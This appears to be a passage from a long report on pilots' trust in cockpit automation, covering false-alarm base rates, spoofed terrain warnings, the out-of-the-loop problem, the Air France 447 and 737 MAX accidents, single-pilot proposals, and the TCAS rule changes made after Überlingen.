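In ten million flights there will be 100 hazards, and the system will warn of practically all of them. It will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, because almost every flight is free of the hazard and could trigger one. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 alerts will therefore be true. In general, the share of alerts that are true is *hd* ÷ (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the share of flights with the hazard, *d* is the share of hazards detected and *f* is the false-alarm rate on other flights.

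| False-alarm rate | False alerts in ten million flights | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 flight in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 flight in 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

Better detection barely changes the share of alerts that are true. Even if the system caught every hazard, only 9% of its alerts would be true at the original false-alarm rate. A pilot who knows only that a system "detects 99.9% of hazards" therefore has almost no basis for deciding whether to believe a particular alert.

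Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, the strength of evidence a system needs before it warns the pilot, but the system will then miss more hazards or warn of them later. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, distinguishes this threshold from sensitivity, the system's ability to tell real events from harmless ones. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better data or a better way of interpreting it.

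Experience can make a pilot's judgment worse. A short-haul pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career should expect one or two false alerts from the system in the example, but has only about a 14% chance of getting a true one. Most such pilots would retire having seen only false alerts or no alerts. If this taught them to act on only half their alerts, about half of all hazards would get through, even though the system detects 99.9% of them.

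A pilot can still be right to obey an alert that is probably false. If 9% of alerts are true, there are ten false alerts for every true one, so obeying them all makes sense if ignoring a real hazard would do more than ten times as much harm as responding needlessly. Terrain warnings usually meet this condition, because an unnecessary climb in empty airspace uses some fuel and frightens the passengers, while flying into a mountain will probably kill everyone on board. The case for obeying a fire message on a twin-engine aircraft is weaker, because a needless shutdown leaves the aircraft with one engine, so the pilot has more reason to check the other indicators first.

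### False terrain warnings from satellite-navigation interference

Pilots now face something like this situation with terrain warning equipment. The equipment compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground, and issues a "PULL UP" command if it predicts a collision. On many aircraft, the position comes from satellite navigation. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that can make the aircraft appear to be somewhere else. The equipment may then warn of a mountain that is actually many miles away.

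In July 2026 EASA revised its safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, which reports false PULL UP alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. While a PULL UP alert is active, the equipment gives traffic alerts lower priority. In busy airspace, a crew that obeys a false warning may therefore climb towards other aircraft just when it is less likely to hear a traffic alert.

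Official figures cover the interference better than the false warnings. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports GPS signal losses from recorded flight data in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, with a provisional 57.1 for 2025. Most of these losses would not have set off a terrain warning. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for the same programme, and an analysis of terrain alerts linked to interference has only been proposed.

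EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article. The article also quotes a belief that the true number is fifty times higher. A researcher quoted by ABC 17 News estimates that GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day. Both estimates imply roughly 300,000 cases a year, but they may not be counting the same thing. None of these numbers is the false-alarm rate needed for the calculation above.

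The rate surely varies widely from place to place. If interference on one route caused a false terrain warning on 1 flight in 100, and the hazard were as rare as in the example, only about one warning in a thousand there would be true. Elsewhere, pilots might be right to believe the same warning immediately. Lee and See's point about particular moments applies here because a crew crossing an affected region has to adjust its trust in the same warning system during one flight.

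The crew can't simply start trusting terrain warnings again when it leaves the interference region. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that satellite receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again*, which reports a false warning on a Boeing 737-800 near Tel Aviv in July 2025, adds that the terrain equipment may keep malfunctioning after GPS returns. IATA lists missing PULL UP calls as well as false ones among the possible effects, so silence is also a less reliable sign that the aircraft is clear of terrain.

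Whether a pilot can check a warning depends on the phase of flight. No terrain reaches 37,000 feet, and the ordinary altimeter uses air pressure, not satellite signals, so pilots can easily recognise a PULL UP warning in cruise as false. During a night approach near hills, the crew may have only seconds to check the warning and no view of the terrain.

EASA recommends that operators train crews to recognise interference, and that crews compare the aircraft's position with ground-based navigation aids and satellite time with other clocks. The bulletin introduces a radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", so that a crew starting a climb can tell controllers that the warning is linked to interference. It gives no general rule for deciding whether a warning is false, and refers crews to the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft. Its recommendations are not mandatory. In February, EASA and EUROCONTROL,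 the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, listed common procedures for false terrain alerts as work for 2026 in their joint *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026).

Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told ABC 17 News he feared that pilots might lose trust in critical safety systems as they got used to such warnings. EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* also warns that frequent false alerts could delay the right response to a real one. The concern is reasonable, but neither source measures whether crews now react more slowly.

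### Which remedies change behaviour

In Skitka's experiment with pairs, telling people to check the aid's instructions did little to reduce errors. One group learned that they could verify the instructions and another that they must, but the second group did not make reliably fewer errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect either. A third group learned about automation bias, including its two kinds of error and how to avoid them. These students made about a third fewer commission errors than the first group, obeying an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions rather than 3.84, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce.

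Practice with a system programmed to make mistakes may work better than a lecture. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw a few wrong diagnoses in training checked more of the evidence afterwards, though still not always enough. An airline could do the same in simulator sessions, but it would have to keep the mistakes rare and realistic, because a pilot who sees the assistant fail in the simulator every six months might come to think it fails as often in flight.

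Pilots need to see the raw data to check an aid's advice, but seeing it is clearly not enough, since Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them. The other information on the screen seems to matter more. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots with aids for handling ice on the aircraft. Some displays described where the ice was, and others told the pilot what to do. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and they did worst with the displays that gave commands.

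A system can also display its level of confidence in its advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that detected icing and advised them on how to respond. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during each of 28 simulated approaches. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working. This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the study tested pilots and measured what happened to the aircraft. However, the remedy depends on the confidence figure being right, and software that lacks relevant data, such as traffic, could still show high confidence.

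Some pilots proposed that, for diversions, they should make their own decision before seeing the advice. This suits decisions that allow a few minutes, but not terrain warnings, when the crew may have to start climbing before they have thought the situation through.

For those warnings, the closest equivalent to a confidence display is a map on the crew's tablet that shows known interference. EASA supports such maps, which use recent data, not live measurements. A crew could use them to see in advance where to distrust the aircraft's indicated position and which other instruments to watch. The maps might also lead a crew to dismiss a real warning inside a marked area, so a trial would need to measure both effects.

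Maps and training can only help crews cope with a high false-alarm rate, and manufacturers have to change the equipment to lower it. EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation electronics, is drafting a requirement that receivers recover once they leave an area of interference. EASA and EUROCONTROL expect the draft to pass open consultation in 2026 or 2027.

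## Can a pilot who only monitors step in when needed?

An inattentive pilot delays a system that waits for approval, but lets a system that acts by itself continue even when it is wrong. Human-on-the-loop designs therefore depend on the pilot to override the system by stopping, reversing or replacing its decisions. A working override button is of little use if the pilot doesn't notice the problem, misunderstands it or runs out of time. People who supervise an automatic process tend to know less about its current state than people who run it themselves, and to be worse at taking it over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

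### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.
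2. A takeover demands more skill than ordinary operation, because the process is already misbehaving. But manual skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves mostly by controlling it and seeing the results.
3. A takeover also demands knowledge of what is happening now, which takes time to build up. Plant operators who worked by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.
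4. Monitoring is a poor way to gain that knowledge, because even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
5. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person can't check those decisions as they happen.

Better automation therefore makes human intervention both rarer and harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

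The fifth step is the least convincing for cockpits. A pilot doesn't have to repeat a computer's calculations to see that the aircraft is descending towards a hill, and Bainbridge accepted that people could still judge whether a result was acceptable. That works for errors with visible effects, but less well for a diversion, where a bad choice of airport may look good until the fuel runs low. The claims about attention and skill are easier to test, and researchers have done so with airline pilots.

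### What pilots think about while monitoring

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly a simulated arrival into New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else, such as dinner.

Some of the results favour automation. When pilots let the computer manage the descent as well as the route, they thought less often about the immediate task (27% of answers, against 50%) and more often about matters such as planning ahead (56%, against 29%). Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels of automation, but varied more with how the flight was going. They made up 21% of answers when pilots were meeting their altitude and speed targets and 7% when pilots were missing them. Unrelated thoughts were most common, at 25%, when nobody was touching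 the automation's controls.

An arrival into New York is busy, so these figures may be too low for a long cruise. In a later experiment, reported in *Vigilance impossible*, the same researchers, Casner and Schooler (2015), gave pilots a practical monitoring task. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, the pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time and missed a quarter of the events they were supposed to catch. Radio calls and other small jobs kept them from getting tired but also made them miss things, so giving a monitoring pilot more to do is not an obvious solution. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is impossible for people even in theory.

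A second pilot doesn't always help. In October 2009, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 was out of contact with controllers for about an hour and 16 minutes and flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet with 144 passengers, according to Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On*. US investigators found that both pilots had been absorbed in a conversation about work schedules, with their laptops open. The autopilot worked throughout, and the flight landed safely after the crew noticed the mistake.

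### Which skills fade

The evidence on skill supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off.

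The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival, they missed 8% of their speed targets with the autopilot on, 23% when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust, and 15% by hand with both aids off. These differences were not statistically significant, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a real decline. Partial automation caused the most trouble when pilots had to abandon an approach and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets with both aids on and 2 of 32 with both off.

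Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in flight, such as a speed more than 10 knots off, so they could have missed a decline in fine control. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots flying a manual approach, concluded that automation does erode fine motor skills.

Thinking skills had held up much worse. When the pilots had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Most could tune the radios, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

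The experimenters then secretly switched off the system that announces instrument failures and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did nothing more. When an altimeter failed, five of the 16 pilots didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed indicator gave false readings, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.) Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

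Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts during the session also had more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually let their minds wander while automation flies lose the ability to deal with unusual events. That is plausible, but the study measured each pilot only once, so weaker pilots may just have let their minds wander more. Pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar failures. The second pilot worked for the experimenters and withheld help that a real colleague would give.

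### How long a takeover takes

A takeover involves detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The time for each varies enormously:

- **Detection** takes a second or two if a loud alarm sounds, but a quiet fault can go unnoticed for minutes. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA of flying with fewer pilots, cite a simulation in which one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated. The other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, and sometimes four minutes.
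- **Diagnosis** may be immediate for a familiar failure. For an unfamiliar one it can outlast several warnings, as it did for half the pilots in the airspeed test.
- **Decision** takes almost no time if the crew has a drilled response, and minutes if it has to choose an airport.
- **Action** takes seconds at the controls, but the aircraft responds later. A jet engine at idle needs several seconds to reach full power.

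The time a pilot has to step in shrinks quickly near the ground. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 12 feet per second. The approach figures below assume this normal descent rate, but a fault that pushes the nose down would leave less time.

| Situation | Time available | Hardest part to fit in |
|---|---|---|
| One engine failed in cruise | Many minutes, sometimes hours | Deciding where to land |
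| Sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet | 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness | Recognising it and putting on a mask |
| Approach, 1,000 feet above the ground | About 80 seconds | Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault |
| Approach, 200 feet | About 16 seconds | Any diagnosis at all |
| Just before landing, 50 feet | About 4 seconds | Everything but a reflex |

To save time, airlines train pilots to act before working out what went wrong, for example by abandoning an unstable approach immediately. Bainbridge described such overlearned responses as a way to gain time, but warned that they work only if the designers have understood every type of failure they must cover. She thought the response to failures that develop within a few seconds had to be automatic, as it is in some emergency systems that act for the pilot. If designers couldn't provide that and the consequences of failure were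 unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process at all.

Cruise looks forgiving by comparison, but a pilot can use up the time by reacting wrongly.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, as designed, because neither could work without reliable airspeed readings. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection.

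Holding the nose and engine power roughly where they were would have kept the aircraft flying until the probes cleared, which took about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, found that the aircraft had left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned to the cockpit after about a minute and a half. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

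The crew detected a problem at once, because the autopilot's disconnection sets off an alarm, and they said aloud that they had lost the speeds. But they failed to diagnose it. According to the BEA, they did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed and never identified the stall, although the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning's design made matters worse. At very low measured speeds, the system classed its data as invalid and the warning stopped, so when the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

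The BEA attributed this to more than poor flying. The co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude, and the failure took them by surprise. The investigators concluded that, given how the warnings worked and how airlines trained their pilots, the industry couldn't count on crews to respond as the procedure assumed. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, so the accident was far from inevitable. But pilots are a weaker safeguard when designers can expect most crews, but not all, to respond correctly.

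### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation stopped working on Air France 447, but in the two 737 MAX accidents the automation kept acting and the crews had to stop it.

Boeing had given the MAX a function called MCAS, which changed the angle of the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to a stall in manual flight. It used data from only one of the two sensors on the nose. If that sensor falsely indicated that a stall was near, MCAS would push the nose down anyway. The pilot could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

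On 29 October 2018, this happened on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The crew could have cut power to the tail's electric motor, but they didn't recognise that the problem called for it, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

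Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day. They eventually cut the power and reached Jakarta, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. One flight proves little, but an extra pilot who is not flying may be well placed to diagnose a strange fault.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. By then, Boeing and the FAA had reminded airlines of the procedure, and the crew cut electrical power to the motor that adjusts the tail. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and at that speed the crew couldn't turn the manual wheel for the tail. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS played a central part, but complained that the Ethiopian report included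 too little about the crew's handling of the thrust and the procedure.

Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within about four seconds. This assumption followed FAA guidance and the industry's habit of treating such a failure as a simple one. Boeing therefore rated the failure "major", a middle category, and so did not have to analyse its possible causes as thoroughly. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail, but the NTSB found that they left out the other warnings a failed sensor would produce. A congressional inquiry later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

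The FAA accepted the assumption partly because it never examined the finished MCAS function as a whole. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Early documents described a version that worked only at high speed and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, but an international panel of regulators found that the FAA had received this information only in fragments. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual didn't fully understand the final version.

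Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA let it return in November 2020 with software that compares both sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up. Pilots also had to train in a simulator first. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose such functions to the FAA and tightens the agency's review of assumptions about how pilots will respond. Most of the technical changes reduce what pilots must do under time pressure, which is more dependable than asking them to react faster.

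### Could one pilot monitor alone?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls in cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight, might come later. EASA commissioned research on whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

The researchers surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and worked through events such as fires, fuel leaks and engine failures to see what would change with one pilot in the cockpit. They also ran two simulator experiments. The A320 experiment covered fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and the A350 experiment covered normal flight and failures.

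In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the A350, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through FOR-DEC together.

Waking the second pilot takes time. Rutten and colleagues cite earlier research in which sleep inertia lasted up to 35 minutes, and a pilot who has just woken also needs a briefing. In their own experiment, they found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest, but there were few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. In the tests of failures, most participants struggled to keep to a fixed recovery period after waking. Several pilots said that such a rule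 wasn't feasible in real operations, and it seemed especially unrealistic when the captain was the one waking up.

The study concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", partly because manufacturers hadn't shared details of the systems they planned. This is weaker than a finding that solo cruise is unsafe. But the researchers also found no technical or procedural substitute for a second pilot's cross-checks. They expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) contends that the purpose of the scheme is to stretch those limits.

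EASA accepted the conclusion in June 2025 and redirected its rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It may reconsider smaller crews if a future "smart cockpit" can reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and deal with security threats, but the technology must first prove beneficial with two pilots on board. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

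Supporters reply that crews have shrunk safely before. Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, note that airliners once carried five people in the cockpit, including a navigator and a flight engineer. But the earlier reductions always left two pilots to check each other. The paper proposes an AI copilot that cross-checks the flight path and flags actions that don't match the pilot's intentions. It would be supported from the ground and introduced gradually, starting with cargo flights. The paper also cites tests by two of the same researchers, in which structured requests to an AI assistant raised ratings of task success by 64% compared with unstructured ones. This result is useful for designing assistants, but the tests didn't compare an assistant with a human colleague.

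Incapacitation detection is perhaps the supporters' most promising answer. A system could notice a problem sooner than a human colleague who needs 90 seconds, and it could prompt the pilot regularly for a response, as similar devices do for train drivers. But Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. Cameras may work poorly with sunglasses or in dim light, and a human colleague can also notice odd behaviour and ask about it. Visits from cabin crew every 15 minutes or so would help with drowsiness, but supporters want to start with cargo flights, which may have no cabin crew.

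Ground support could take over some of the work of finding an airport or checking a calculation. It is a less convincing replacement for a second pilot in a sudden emergency, because someone on the ground who joins after the failure lacks current knowledge of the flight, as Bainbridge described, and can't hear, smell or feel what is happening on board. In 2010, an engine explosion on Qantas Flight 32 cut hundreds of cables and produced a flood of messages, some of them dangerous to follow, such as advice to pump fuel into damaged tanks. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* cites it as a case for human crews, because the pilots worked out which messages to ignore and landed all 469 people safely. But five pilots were in the cockpit that day, so they had far more help than a reduced crew would. A ground team relying on data from the same broken sensors would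 have had to work out which data to believe.

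## How did collision-avoidance advice become an instruction that pilots must follow?

Two airliners on a collision course may be less than a minute from impact, so their crews need the drilled response that Bainbridge described. Equipment on board detects the danger and issues a resolution advisory. Since 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow the advisory even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. This requirement, which followed one near miss and one collision, is aviation's fullest example of a rule that makes pilots defer to an automated system.

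The equipment, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), runs conventional software that follows rules and thresholds written by engineers. According to FAA slides from 2024, the United States has required it since 1994 on turbine aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats, and Europe now requires it on smaller ones too.

### How TCAS II works

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the 2002 collision over Überlingen, describes the system in detail. An encounter between two equipped aircraft at high altitude runs as follows:

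1. **Interrogation.** Each aircraft sends radio queries to the transponders of others nearby. The delay before a reply gives the distance, an antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.
2. **Time to closest approach.** The computer divides the distance by the closing speed, with an extra margin for aircraft that converge slowly, and repeats the calculation every second.
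3. **Traffic advisory.** At about 48 seconds, a voice calls "traffic, traffic". The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the bearing is too imprecise.
4. **Resolution advisory.** At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft would pass too close vertically, the computer compares a climb with a descent and selects one. It assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute.
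5. **Coordination.** The two computers exchange their choices by radio so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". If both pick the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses decides which one changes.
6. **Revision.** The computer can later demand a faster climb or descent, relax the advisory or reverse it. It announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

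Data from one of the aircraft at Überlingen show how well the timing works. The two aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart at the traffic advisory and 7.11 miles apart at the resolution advisory 14 seconds later. They were closing at about 0.2 miles per second, which put them 49 seconds from meeting at the first alert and 35 seconds at the second. They collided 50 seconds after the first alert and 36 seconds after the second.

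Because the advisories given to two aircraft are coordinated, each crew's safety depends on the other crew obeying. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will meet 30 seconds after their crews react. At 1,500 feet per minute, each can climb or descend about 750 feet in that time, ignoring the time it takes to build up vertical speed. If both crews obey, the aircraft pass about 1,500 feet apart. If one obeys and the other stays level, they pass about 750 feet apart. If one obeys and the other moves the wrong way at the same rate, they are still at the same altitude when they meet, because the second crew's manoeuvre cancels the separation gained by the first.

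### The near-collision over Japan

On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. The airline's Flight 958, a DC-10, was cruising in the opposite direction at 37,000 feet. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed the encounter from recordings.

A trainee controller was handling both flights, and his supervisor was commenting on his earlier work when the radar screen showed a conflict alert at 15:54:15. Both aircraft received traffic advisories within four seconds. At 15:54:27, the trainee told Flight 907, the 747, to descend to 35,000 feet, an instruction he had meant for Flight 958. Flight 907's crew read it back with their own flight number, but neither controller noticed the mistake.

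At 15:54:34, TCAS instructed the DC-10 to descend and, a second later, the 747 to climb. The recording of the 747's reply to the controller has "climb, climb, climb" in the background. The 747's captain had already disconnected the autopilot and reduced thrust, so he kept descending. The DC-10's captain followed his advisory and descended too.

The controllers could no longer help. The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn but got no reply. At 15:54:55, the supervisor took over and told "Japan air 957" to descend, but no such flight was nearby. Seven seconds later she told Flight 907 to climb, which TCAS had been advising for almost half a minute, and again nobody answered. The 747's captain then pushed the nose down sharply and passed beneath the DC-10 at about 15:55:11.

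The two aircraft were carrying 677 people. The Aviation Safety Network puts their closest distance at 105 to 165 metres horizontally and 20 to 60 metres vertically. The push threw people and objects around the 747's cabin and injured 100 people, nine of them seriously.

The 747's captain explained that he had trusted the controller to know the whole traffic situation. He had also begun descending before the advisory came, and feared that climbing with so little thrust could stall the aircraft. Although he had good visibility and had first spotted the DC-10 from about 40 miles away, it seemed to him to be flying level. It had in fact started down about nine seconds after its advisory, and from 15:54:54 an arrow on the 747's display showed that it was descending.

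His airline's manual required him to comply immediately with an advisory unless he considered that unsafe. US guidance already warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory because of a controller's instruction, and British guidance told them to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction. A company training video from 1998 had also covered this danger, and both captains had attended the class, but knowing about the conflict in principle did not resolve it for a pilot who was already descending.

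In its report of 12 July 2002, the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, to state explicitly that pilots should comply with advisories. Eleven days earlier, much the same sequence of events had killed 71 people in Germany.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet under Zurich's control, where one controller was working alone while his colleague rested.

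| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | Pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS calls "climb" | TCAS calls "descend" | Finishes the instruction |
| 34 | | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts down | |
| 33 | A copilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
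| 29 | Crew confirms the descent | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | TCAS calls "increase descent" | |
| 19 | | | Reports traffic to the Tupolev's right, when it is to the left |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | |
| 8 | TCAS calls "increase climb"; the copilot speaks up again | | |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's pilots were paying attention. They had noticed the Boeing on their display more than two minutes before the collision and had probably seen its lights. But only a copilot with no official duties on that flight argued for the climb, and the instructor, who was the pilot in command and the company's chief pilot, overruled him.

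The crew also had several reasons to descend. As in Japan, the controller's instruction came seven or eight seconds before the TCAS advisory, so the pilot was already pushing the nose down when the advisory came. The Tupolev's flight manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, after looking outside, and called TCAS an additional instrument. But another passage prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. Under Russia's rules, a pilot who noticed another aircraft on the left at the same altitude was to descend, although nobody knows whether the crew thought of this. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

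The Boeing's crew did what their training required. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, and if either had stayed level, they would probably have missed each other by several hundred feet or more. They could have passed safely if both crews had obeyed the controller or both had obeyed TCAS, but one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

### How the rule changed

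Before the collision, ICAO's procedures for flight crews described TCAS information as intended to "assist pilots". ICAO added that nothing in them should stop captains from using "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. In a separate text, ICAO said that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident.

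ICAO revised its procedures in 2003. A bulletin on the Japanese near-collision from SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, summarises the present rule. Pilots must follow an advisory promptly and accurately, must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and must give it priority over a controller's instruction. The exception is when following the advisory would clearly endanger the aircraft. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight operators, gives terrain and a stall as examples. A captain also keeps the general right to depart from these rules in an emergency.

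Crews may no longer disregard an advisory because they can see the other aircraft. In 2001, German and US guidance both allowed this if the crew had definitely identified the traffic and could stay clear of it. The stricter rule makes sense after two accidents in which crews saw the other aircraft and still moved towards its altitude. A crew may also be looking at the wrong aircraft, as Japan Airlines' own manual had warned.

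The duty falls on the pilot because the controller may not know about the advisory. Once an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the aircraft the manoeuvre affects, and should not issue contrary instructions. But the controller relies on a radio call to know about the manoeuvre. At Überlingen the call came 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the channel was busy, and over Japan the DC-10's crew called only after the two aircraft had passed each other.

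A crew that does not respond to a collision-avoidance advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation", according to US FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

A duty to obey also makes faults in the advice more serious. The version of TCAS on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse an advisory if the situation changed, but it didn't when they descended together within 100 feet of each other. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), European monitoring had revealed weaknesses in the reversal logic when one aircraft does not follow its advisory. This led to a proposed change in 2004, which the laboratory and an FAA centre tested in simulations designed to expose the limits of the logic.

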